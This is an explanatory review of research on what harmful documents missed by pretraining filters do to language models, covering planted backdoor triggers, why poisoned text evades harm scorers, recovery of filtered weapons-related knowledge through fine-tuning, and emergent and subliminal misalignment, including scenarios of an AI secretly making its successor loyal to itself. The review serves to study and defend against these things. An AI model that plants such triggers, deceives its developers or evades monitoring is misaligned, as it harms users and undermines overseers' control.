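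This probably doesn't carry over to a filtered web corpus, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. The German effect vanished when they removed the trigger or replaced the clean examples with general instructions that did not resemble the planted ones. It also weakened when training steps contained fewer than one planted example on average. In the 500-million-document example, only about one kept document in 20,000 is a miss, so many training steps would contain none.

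Even so, the result shows a limit of harm filters, which score one document at a time. If a document's effect depends on what else is in the corpus, no score based on that document alone can fully predict it.

### From planted documents to missed ones

A filter that misses 25,000 documents has not necessarily failed, even though 250 planted documents can change a model. None of these five studies trained a model on documents that a real harm filter had missed. Missed documents would have a similar effect only if they all taught the model the same simple thing and shared a trigger that clean text does not contradict.

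Each of the 250 documents taught the model to write gibberish after the same trigger. Missed documents teach many different things, such as insulting a reader, praising a massacre, or running a scam. The relevant number is how many of them teach the same thing. If the 25,000 misses were spread evenly over 1,000 lessons, there would be 25 documents for each, well below the 100 that failed to teach the gibberish response.

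Variety weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because web text is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose the second most common lesson has half as many documents as the most common one, the third has a third as many, and so on. Then each of the thirteen most common lessons has more than 250 documents. Repetition could further reduce the number of missed pages needed. If each page appeared seven times, the maximum in *Olmo 3*, 36 missed pages would give the model 252 exposures. Souly and colleagues did not test whether repeats count as much as new documents, but Graf and colleagues shifted preferences by planting copies of just 40 short passages.

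The trigger is a bigger problem. A language model learns what tends to follow a given context. Say that *n* documents show an unwanted behavior in some context and *m* documents show ordinary behavior in the same context. As a rough approximation, the model will come to expect the unwanted behavior with probability

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

If the trigger appears nowhere else, *m* is zero and the fraction is 1, however large the corpus is. There only need to be enough planted documents for the model to learn the pattern. This may be why Souly and colleagues found that the planted documents' share of the corpus made no difference.

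Most missed documents have no such trigger. An abusive reply on a forum follows a post much like many others that received civil replies. If there are 250 abusive replies and 50,000 civil ones, the abusive share is 0.5%. If the corpus doubles and the number of abusive replies stays the same, that share halves. The share of abusive replies should therefore matter for behavior in ordinary contexts.

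The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted are a partial exception, because they had no trigger and the number of planted documents still seemed to matter more than their share of the training data. Pages that compare Citroën directly with Renault may have been too rare to offset the planted text. The researchers also tested their base models with questions formatted like the planted text, and the format may have acted as a weak trigger.

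Accidental triggers are possible. In the German experiment, an ordinary first name served as a trigger. A closed online community may have slang or spellings that nobody else uses, and a model could learn to answer that slang with the community's attitudes. Clean text would not counteract this, because it doesn't contain the slang. The damage would be mostly limited to users who write that way.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the behavior is simple. Writing gibberish and switching to German are easy to learn and look much the same every time. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. Hu and colleagues' results with agents suggest that they do, and even there the target behavior was one fixed command. Deceiving people or seeking power takes different words and actions in every situation, so a model can't do either by repeating a memorized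 string.

The closest evidence for a change in a model's general tendencies comes from the 194 examples of gamed tests, which made the model's answers to unrelated questions worse. But those examples were a fifth of a small fine-tuning set, and the effect depended on the special prompt. Experiments on ordinary text about misbehaving AI, which has no planted trigger, give more direct evidence about general tendencies.

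Deliberate poisoning remains a threat, but harm filters are poorly suited to stopping much of it. Gibberish, German sentences and praise for a car brand are not harmful to read, so a scorer for toxicity or dangerous biology is unlikely to flag them. Ordinary cleaning doesn't single out planted text either. When Graf and colleagues put pages with planted text through a standard set of language and quality filters, 5.5% survived, compared with 7.2% of similar pages without it. Lowering a harm filter's threshold would remove more harmless documents without stopping this kind of attack.

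### When misses share a blind spot

Real scorers miss some kinds of harm more often than others, whereas the point about variety assumes that a filter misses documents more or less at random. HarmFormer, for example, has low recall on pages that promote hate or violence. If a corpus held 5,000 of those pages and 5,000 toxic sexual pages, HarmFormer would miss 2,800 of the first kind and 600 of the second. Pages that promote hate or violence would go from half of the harmful pages before filtering to 82% of those left after it.

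A blind spot can be much narrower than that. Suppose that 5,000 of the 500,000 harmful documents in the example come from one extremist community that writes in coded spelling, and that the scorer misses all of them. It catches 96% of everything else, so its overall recall is still 95%. The community wrote 1% of the harmful documents but accounts for 20% of the 25,000 misses. A random test set of 1,000 harmful documents would contain only about ten from this community, too few to affect the recall figure much. The filter would still leave all 5,000 of the community's documents in the corpus, twenty times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.

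Such misses resemble planted documents far more than a random sample would. The coded spelling that hides them from the scorer is also rare in clean text, so it could act as a trigger. If members of the community mostly say the same things, the content is also uniform. This is the strongest argument for treating the 250-document result as a warning about accidental misses.

The case is still incomplete. Documents can escape a scorer for the same reason and have nothing else in common. For example, HarmFormer misses harmful text far down a long page, whatever the text is about. Uniform misses also don't make a complex behavior easier to learn. With 2,500 documents, half as many as the 5,000 coded ones, Hu and colleagues got their agent to run the planted command on 1.4% of prompts. A model might well learn to continue the community's slogans from 5,000 documents, but becoming hostile toward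 people in general is a much larger step.

False positives can make a blind spot worse. Filters often wrongly remove pages that report on violence without endorsing it, and those pages could counteract the ones the filter misses. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 pages about an extremist movement, of which 500 support it and the rest report on it or criticize it. If the filter misses all 500 and wrongly removes 60% of the others because they describe violence, the share of pages about the movement that support it rises from 5% to about 12%. By the rough formula above, the model would then be more likely to write in support of the movement than it would be without filtering.

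Lowering the threshold does little about a blind spot in the scorer, because the harmful documents it misses there can score as low as harmless ones. A lower threshold recovers documents that score just below the old one. In the example, raising recall from 95% to 98% this way might catch 15,000 of the scattered misses and none of the 5,000 coded documents, which would then make up half of the remaining misses.

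A second scorer with different weaknesses has a better chance of catching the missed documents. When Maini and colleagues added a language model to their small classifier, the language model caught about 70% of the harmful pages the classifier had missed, but the combination also produced many more false positives.

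## What do missed documents cost when the target is hazardous knowledge?

If a model learns a dangerous fact from a missed document, anyone who asks the right question may get that fact, without needing a trigger. A filter can keep most of the hazardous knowledge out of a model even if it misses some documents, but the first few percent of misses seem to reduce this benefit more than later ones. The model can also regain the knowledge after training, and estimates of how much text this takes differ more than a thousandfold.

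### Lost knowledge measured in compute

Small models know too little about weapons for a filter's effect to show. Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether filters could remove medical knowledge, the target domain, while preserving biology, the nearest retained domain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For some models they removed whole medical documents, and for others they replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

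They compared the models by their loss on medical papers. Loss is the prediction error that training reduces, so a model that knows more medicine has a lower medical loss. They then converted each loss into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computing power spent on the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest model, removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

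Larger models in the series trained on proportionally more text, so training compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown means that the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the models trained, which makes it less certain than the 30.

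Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering, because the method directly blocks practice at predicting medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models with questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions from the public, the token-filtered models answered correctly roughly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

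One of these questions was how adults usually get botulism, a rare form of food poisoning. The unfiltered model gave the correct answer, contaminated food. The document-filtered model's answer still linked botulism to food but listed the wrong microbes. A model trained with medical tokens masked gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

Document filtering left more medical knowledge behind than token filtering, even though its scorer did better on its own test, with an F1 of 0.94 against 0.89 for the token scorer. This happened because medical text was spread across most of the corpus. By the token scorer's count, 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document scorer flagged only 18% of documents. At least 59% of all documents therefore stayed in the corpus with some medical text in them.

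A filter can correctly keep a document that still teaches the model a little medicine, so a count of missed documents understates the missed text. Many short passages can together teach a model something. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

### The first misses cost the most

Rathi and Radford also deliberately flipped a random share of their token scorer's labels, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones were removed, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The scorer already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 5% of its labels, for example, would raise that to about 15%.

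Even small increases in the error rate weakened the filter sharply when the rate was low, but further increases made little difference once it was high. The slowdown roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divided the slowdown by about the same factor. Going from 10% to 20% errors would then reduce the slowdown by the same proportion as going from 20% to 40%.

Random flips produce both kinds of error, but the misses probably did most of this damage, since removing harmless text does not teach a model medicine. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied only the misses. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the target, and let a chosen share of the Spanish stories through. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly even when only a small share got through.

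A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a filter misses a share *m* of the target documents at random, and a certain fact appears in *k* of them. The chance that at least one copy of the fact stays in the corpus is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*

| Documents that contain the fact | Chance it survives if the filter misses 5% | Chance it survives if the filter misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
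| 100 | 99% | 63% |

A filter with 95% recall completely removes nearly all the facts that appear in one document, but almost none of those that appear in a hundred. The model won't learn every fact that gets through, because it often needs to see a fact several times to learn it. Spanish is an extreme case of repetition, since every Spanish story uses the same grammar and common words. A specialized laboratory method may appear in only a handful of papers, so a filter with ordinary recall is much more likely to keep it out.

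The calculation assumes that misses are random. If a scorer misses every lecture transcript, for example, any fact that appears in a transcript survives, however rare the fact is.

In the earlier example, raising recall from 95% to 99% still let through more than enough documents for a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted. For hazardous knowledge, the same improvement should make a real difference. If the power law holds, it would help more than raising recall from 50% to 54%.

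Documents missed early in training also matter. When Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training to start filtering, the filter was about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the midtraining data, which is smaller and takes less compute to score, would let through all the target text in the much longer pretraining stage.

The harm from a missed document also depends on what the developer does with the documents that the scorer catches. Instead of removing the labeled target text, Shilov and colleagues kept it in training but let it change only a small, dedicated part of the model, which they deleted afterwards. Unlabeled target text also changed mostly that part, so the deletion removed some of what the model had learned from missed documents. As the share of missed documents rose, this method lost its effect more slowly than filtering did. However, it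 led to a higher loss on English, the language they wanted the model to keep.

### Lowering the threshold to catch more

A developer who can't improve the scorer can still reduce misses by lowering the threshold. Rathi and Radford tested this by removing larger and larger shares of the tokens, again in models of up to 521 million parameters. As the models grew, those trained on heavily filtered text came closer to the ideal of having little medical knowledge but extensive knowledge of everything else.

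A large enough model can learn the retained subjects from the harmless text that remains after filtering at a low threshold. However, the models trained on heavily filtered data were worse at predicting all kinds of text, including text unrelated to medicine.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad scorer can make an effective filter, given enough computing power. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from moving the threshold of their best scorer. A low threshold only partly makes up for a bad scorer, which gives many medical tokens such low scores that catching them would mean removing far more harmless text. In a separate comparison, they set every scorer to remove 20% of tokens, and the more accurate scorers generally made better filters.

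### Exam scores after filtering out weapons knowledge

Experiments closer to real weapons knowledge have used exam questions to measure how much of that knowledge filtering removes. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on the same number of filtered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related science from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each).

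They report this drop of 2.9 points as a 33% reduction. The questions have four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing still gets 25% right by guessing. Only the score above 25% reflects knowledge, and the filter removed a third of it:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one, a third less. Given the margins of error, the reduction could be between about 28% and 39%. The unfiltered model knew only about one answer in nine, so the result is weak evidence about a model that knows most of them.

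Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce misses by adding a list of dangerous names that flagged documents alongside their classifier. The list brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier had already caught most documents containing those names.

O'Brien and colleagues achieved larger reductions with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their strict filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of pretraining and 9.4% of midtraining documents. Their two-stage filter added a classifier that cleared some of the flagged documents, and it removed 5.0% of midtraining documents.

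The researchers tested the models on a public set of 1,273 questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. Many could be answered without knowing the biology, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So for the multiple-choice test, they dropped the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly after seeing only the answer options. In a second, harder test, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

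| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | Average | Reduction above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% | |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% | 67% |
| Word list | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 63% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 62% |
| Two-stage | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 31.0% | 59% |

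The last column applies Chen and colleagues' formula to the average score. All four filters removed roughly two-thirds of the measured knowledge. On the harder test, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Their remaining advantage on multiple choice may come partly from test-taking tricks that dropping questions did not fully account for.

Adding the classifier can only increase misses, but the average score rose by at most about one point. Since each row describes a single model, chance could explain a difference that small. Either the classifier missed few harmful documents, or the model learned little from them that the exam tested.

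Removing more than 8% of the data hardly hurt the models on most general benchmarks, so O'Brien and colleagues think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

### How much text brings the knowledge back?

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it on the subject that a filter kept out of its pretraining data. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers release for download. Such training also gives a rough idea of how much text a model needs to learn the filtered subject.

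O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 24,000 papers on the target subject. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and around 10,000 training steps. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It failed after far less fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it, though the same articles did not improve the filtered models' scores.

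Glarou and Jaggi got a very different result. They removed the 20% of their corpus that looked most medical and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the rest. After they fine-tuned it on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers from the PubMed archive, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The removed text would have supplied about 4 billion training tokens, or 40,000 times as many.

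Smaller models needed slightly more, up to 0.13 million tokens, so the amount did not grow with model size even though the larger models had trained on far more filtered text.

Other defenses raised the requirement for the same model:

| Defense | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
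| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, with training against medical text throughout pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last row shows the method *DETER* is named after. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. This multiplied the required text by 20 with little loss of general ability, but the new total of 2 million tokens is still not much text.

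Shilov and colleagues also measured recovery, in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model needed 85 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, or 92 million if they had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The published figures range from 0.1 million to more than 305 million tokens.

The choice of test probably explains part of this range. Medical papers have their own style and layout, which a model can learn to predict from very little text. Glarou and Jaggi did not give their unfiltered model this practice before the comparison, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning the style. Learning the style does not raise a model's score on an exam about specific facts. If their document filter worked like the one in Rathi and Radford's experiments, it also left many scattered medical passages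 in the corpus, so the filtered model may have needed only a little more text to recover what it had learned from them.

For that reason, the figure of 0.1 million tokens is better evidence of how fast a model adapts to a subject than of how fast it learns dangerous details. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 305 million tokens may instead be too high, because better text or training settings might have recovered more of the knowledge with fewer tokens.

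Neither figure converts directly into a tolerable number of missed documents. The 25,000 missed documents in the earlier example contain 25 million tokens, 250 times what Glarou and Jaggi needed but less than a third of what Shilov and colleagues needed. Fine-tuning also concentrates the text at the end of training, at a learning rate the experimenters chose for fast recovery, so a model should learn less per token from missed documents scattered among billions of other tokens.

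The cost and difficulty of collecting text also help protect against attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the papers and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But the protection is weaker if an attacker needs little text. At 1,000 tokens per document, 0.1 million tokens is only 100 documents, which one person could gather in a day if they were public.

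### Can a model infer or look up what the filter removed?

Even a filter with no misses removes only the text that states dangerous facts, and a capable model might work those facts out from the ordinary science it still learns. A reader of forum posts by O'Brien (2026), the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, gave the example of a user asking a model that knows nothing about bombs for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in all directions within a second. The model might design one from general physics and chemistry. People first invented bombs without instructions, so a sufficiently capable model could presumably do the same.

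This objection is weaker for knowledge that comes from experiments. Reasoning alone cannot supply the measured properties of a particular virus strain or show which step of a laboratory procedure usually fails. Larger models have not closed the gap so far either. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdowns kept growing up to the largest model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports a similar trend for a method that stores knowledge of each dangerous subject in a removable module. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without the module widened as the models got larger.

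However, these tests measured how well models predict text, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter missed. Misses would then do more harm as models improve.

Anthropic adds that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking could be one of them, since it relies on ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot reports that it filtered the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to curb the model's hacking ability, but O'Brien considers the results on the company's private benchmarks weak. Either missed documents or general programming skill could explain this. If programming skill was the main cause, higher recall would have changed little.

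A filtered model can look up missing facts more easily than it can infer them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers about the target subject. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary. They could still use facts they were given, so a filtered model with a search tool could recover whatever the tool can find.

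In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that this added little danger, because a person with a search tool could read the same pages without a model. O'Brien has since given up that argument, which dates from when most people used language models as chatbots. AI agents now carry out long tasks and help even people who already have the relevant knowledge. O'Brien can program, for example, but still gets a great deal of help from agents that run experiments around the clock. In the post, O'Brien says that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the original paper may have been too optimistic.

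Lookup is less of a problem, and can even be useful, when users can reach the model only through the developer's service, because the developer can monitor what the model searches for and writes. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without built-in knowledge would have to reason at length about a dangerous task, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could also keep sensitive papers in a separate database and open it only to trusted users.

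While monitoring is unreliable, a filter still helps when a user gets past the monitor but has no access to the information missing from the model. A developer with reliable monitoring would not need the filter, because monitoring that could stop a model from finding and using dangerous facts could also stop it from revealing facts it already knows.

Open-weight models have no such monitor once someone has downloaded them. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made it harder for their models to use dangerous text in the prompt, which filtering does not prevent well. But no combination of defenses they tested held up when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

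Filtering achieves less when a model can infer or look up the removed information, and for the same reason a missed document does less harm. If a model can find a fact with one search, a missed document containing that fact gives users little they didn't already have. A miss does the most harm when the information is hard to find and hard to derive, such as a protocol that never appeared in a paper but was once posted on an obscure website. A filter with high average recall may still miss that page, and an exam based on published papers would not reveal that the model had learned from it.

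## What do missed documents cost when the target is a disposition?

A few ordinary misses probably change a model's average behavior very little. In the most direct pretraining experiment, adding more than seven million documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points. But that experiment could not detect bad behavior that appears only in rare situations. A scorer that judges content may also miss some documents at any threshold, because text can change how a model behaves without looking harmful.

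### Removing and adding text about AI

People have written a lot about AI systems that lie, scheme or turn on their makers. A model that trains on this text may learn that AI assistants behave that way. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, with misalignment meaning behavior that goes against what developers and users want. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data.

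Tice and colleagues designed their word list for recall and accepted low precision. They labeled 529 documents by hand, 230 of which showed AI systems or other intelligent nonhumans in conflict with people. The list was supposed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data, and it flagged 9.30% of pretraining and 7.88% of midtraining data. Catching all 230 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.3%, by the 3/*n* rule. The true rate could be higher, because they wrote the list with these documents in mind.

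Two other models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens (5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). The AI takes the misaligned action in one model's documents and the good action in the other's, often after considering the misaligned one.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook. No synthetic documents matched these questions, so they test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios.

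The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. All the models received the same post-training, and the post-trained results used a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
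| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered, plus well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

In the base models, filtering lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 points. Adding text about misbehaving AI raised them by 6 points but had no effect on the textbook questions. Adding text about well-behaved AI lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 points, more than twice as much as filtering did.

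Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained with extra text about misbehaving AI did about as badly as random guessing. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders. The unfiltered model favored one position more than the other models did, which may have pushed its score toward 50% and made filtering look better than it was. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. A model would have to answer almost three-quarters of the questions by position alone to go from 31% to 45%. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time, a much weaker bias.

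Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering on the article questions to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the prompt. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than both the unfiltered and filtered models under all four prompts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target, but they did not test this.

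Each row describes a single training run, and other differences in training can matter more than the filter. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to three open models of similar size from other developers. With the same prompt, those models chose the misaligned action 8% to 19% of the time, compared with 28% for the filtered model.

### From added documents to missed ones

Tice and colleagues added far more text about misbehaving AI than a reasonably good filter would miss. They added about 2,780 documents for each article question, eleven times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their models. In the 500-million-document example, missed documents make up 0.005% of the tokens, 1/200 of the share that Tice and colleagues added. If the effect were proportional to that share, the missed documents would raise misaligned choices by 0.03 percentage points.

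In the filtered model, removing almost all text about AI lowered misaligned choices by 14 points. If the list had missed 5% of that text and the effect were proportional to the amount removed, the reduction would have been 0.7 points smaller. This estimate assumes that all the flagged text was equally harmful, but some of it was neutral, and the experiment can't show which of the removed documents mattered.

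Missed documents seem to matter even less when the developer adds documents about well-behaved AI to the corpus. Filtering then lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by only 5 points in the base model and 2 after post-training. When the prompt gave only instructions for answering, the post-trained model did slightly worse with filtering than without it. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain does not justify the effort of filtering and the risk of removing useful text.

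But the good text has to be fairly specific. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with friendly AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents about an AI making high-stakes choices. Even those documents hardly changed the model's results on a test of general personality traits, so they may not offset missed text that teaches a different kind of bad behavior.

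### Does half the bad text do half the damage?

Both estimates assume that damage is proportional to the dose. Tice and colleagues did not test a series of doses, but studies of other behaviors suggest that the first small dose causes a disproportionate share of the effect. If that is also true here, missed documents do more damage than these estimates indicate.

When Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences in models, a tenth of the largest dose produced half as much shift as the largest dose in the smallest model, and nearly as much in the largest model. If text about AI worked the same way, a filter with 90% recall might remove half of the text's effect or less.

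In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve for image-generating models. They trained versions of the same model on sets of about 8 million images, each with a different share of unsafe images, then generated 10,000 images with each version. Nine in ten of the prompts were designed to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
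|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The first 1.2% of unsafe images in the training data caused about two-fifths of the total rise in unsafe output, although it was only an eighth of the largest share tested. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output among 8 million images and 26.2% among 1 million. This fits the earlier example of abusive and civil forum replies better than it fits the backdoor results.

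The entire rise comes from provocative prompts. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, regardless of its training data. These models generate images, not text, and generating a violent picture is not a disposition in the same sense as deceiving people.

More bad text does not always make a model worse, and the timing also matters. Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw documents about misbehaving AI only late in training. When midtraining included 500 million tokens of these documents, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 67% on the article questions and from 40% to 60% on the textbook questions. When the same amount came in a short extra stage at the end, where it made up half the text, the rates were 74% and 68%. Some of this increase survived post-training, after which both models chose the misaligned action on 42% to 43% of the article questions,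 compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

The model that saw documents about misbehaving AI throughout its training saw ten times as many in pretraining as in midtraining, yet it made misaligned choices only 51% of the time. That rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of bad text stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. A document missed in midtraining probably does more harm than one missed in pretraining.

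*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports another irregular dose curve, in a model with 120 billion parameters. The added text described misaligned behavior but said that it occurs only in a special mode, marked by an invented token. This was meant to keep the behavior out of the model's normal mode. The benefit did not grow steadily over nine doses from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens, possibly because beyond about 300 million tokens the model learned more from the examples of misbehavior than from the statement restricting them to the special mode. Whether a document helps or harms could therefore depend on the dose.

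### Rare situations and open-ended tasks

Tice and colleagues measured how often a model picked the worse of two written options across thousands of questions. They did not test for behavior that appears only after a rare cue, or whether a few hundred documents could teach such behavior. Their models also did not have to plan or act on their own. A model could recognize the better option and still deceive someone during a long task, but models of this size were too weak to test realistically for that.

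Research on emergent misalignment shows how an average can hide a problem. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

They then tested whether mixing in good examples prevents this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it open questions such as how to make a quick buck. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. But when they also asked the model to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code, and 25.0% with 90%.

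The cue can be an ordinary topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

So the good examples had limited the bad behavior to situations resembling the bad examples, but hadn't eliminated it. Harmful documents that a filter misses are also mixed with far more ordinary text, so they too might teach behavior that standard tests don't reveal. But Dubiński and colleagues report this effect for mixtures with at least 5% insecure code, which is a thousand times the share of missed tokens in the 500-million-document example. They also used fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can change a model quickly.

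### When the text does not look harmful

A harm scorer can't catch text that looks harmless, and some of that text still changes a model's dispositions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad advice about medicine, law or security. Filtering had already removed every answer that was openly harmful or that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. After fine-tuning on the remaining 5,400 examples on each subject, the models still gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of unrelated questions. After fine-tuning on good advice about the same subjects, the rate was below 1%.

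An expert could still recognize the bad advice, but examples with nothing wrong in them can also change a model's persona. Clarke and colleagues did this with 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the assistant gave a name that went out of use after the 1830s. As in their German experiment, these examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones, here 20,000 in which other users got names still in use. The model then answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century 72% of the time. This persona is harmless, but the method shows that a document's content may reveal little about its effect.

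In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait by training on data from a teacher model that has it. The data may have no visible connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether a filter could stop a student from becoming misaligned this way. They first made a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning it on narrow bad examples. The student then wrote its own answers to ordinary prompts, and training adjusted it according to the probability the teacher assigned to each word. In some runs, another language model first removed the roughly 15% to 20% of the student's answers that looked misaligned or incoherent. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers in later tests.

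| Student model | With filtering | Without filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Removing the visibly bad answers made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence about pretraining filters than it appears, because the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities on every answer that passed the filter, while a model in ordinary pretraining learns only from the text.

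Another of their experiments is closer to that situation. A misaligned Llama teacher solved 7,500 math problems, a filter removed any visibly misaligned solutions, and the student trained on the text of the rest. The student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 25.6%. When the teacher instead answered prompts on a wide range of everyday subjects, the rate reached 57.6%, even though those answers were also filtered. Fine-tuning on harmless data can itself weaken a model's safety training, so the teacher's misalignment may not explain the whole increase. Still, a correct solution to a math problem contains nothing that a scorer for deception or power-seeking is meant to flag.

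Text can also look harmful but have little effect. Vetter and colleagues identified patterns of internal activity that grew stronger when a model became misaligned, then searched a million web documents for those that activated these patterns most. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A filter that scored the stories as harmful because of their content would remove them and might keep question-and-answer pages that do more damage.

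### Why pretraining may be different

All these results on emergent and subliminal misalignment come from fine-tuning or from training a student model on a teacher model's output. The bad examples in those experiments are concentrated, similar in format and close to the end of training, whereas the web pages a pretraining filter misses are scattered among far more text and followed by post-training.

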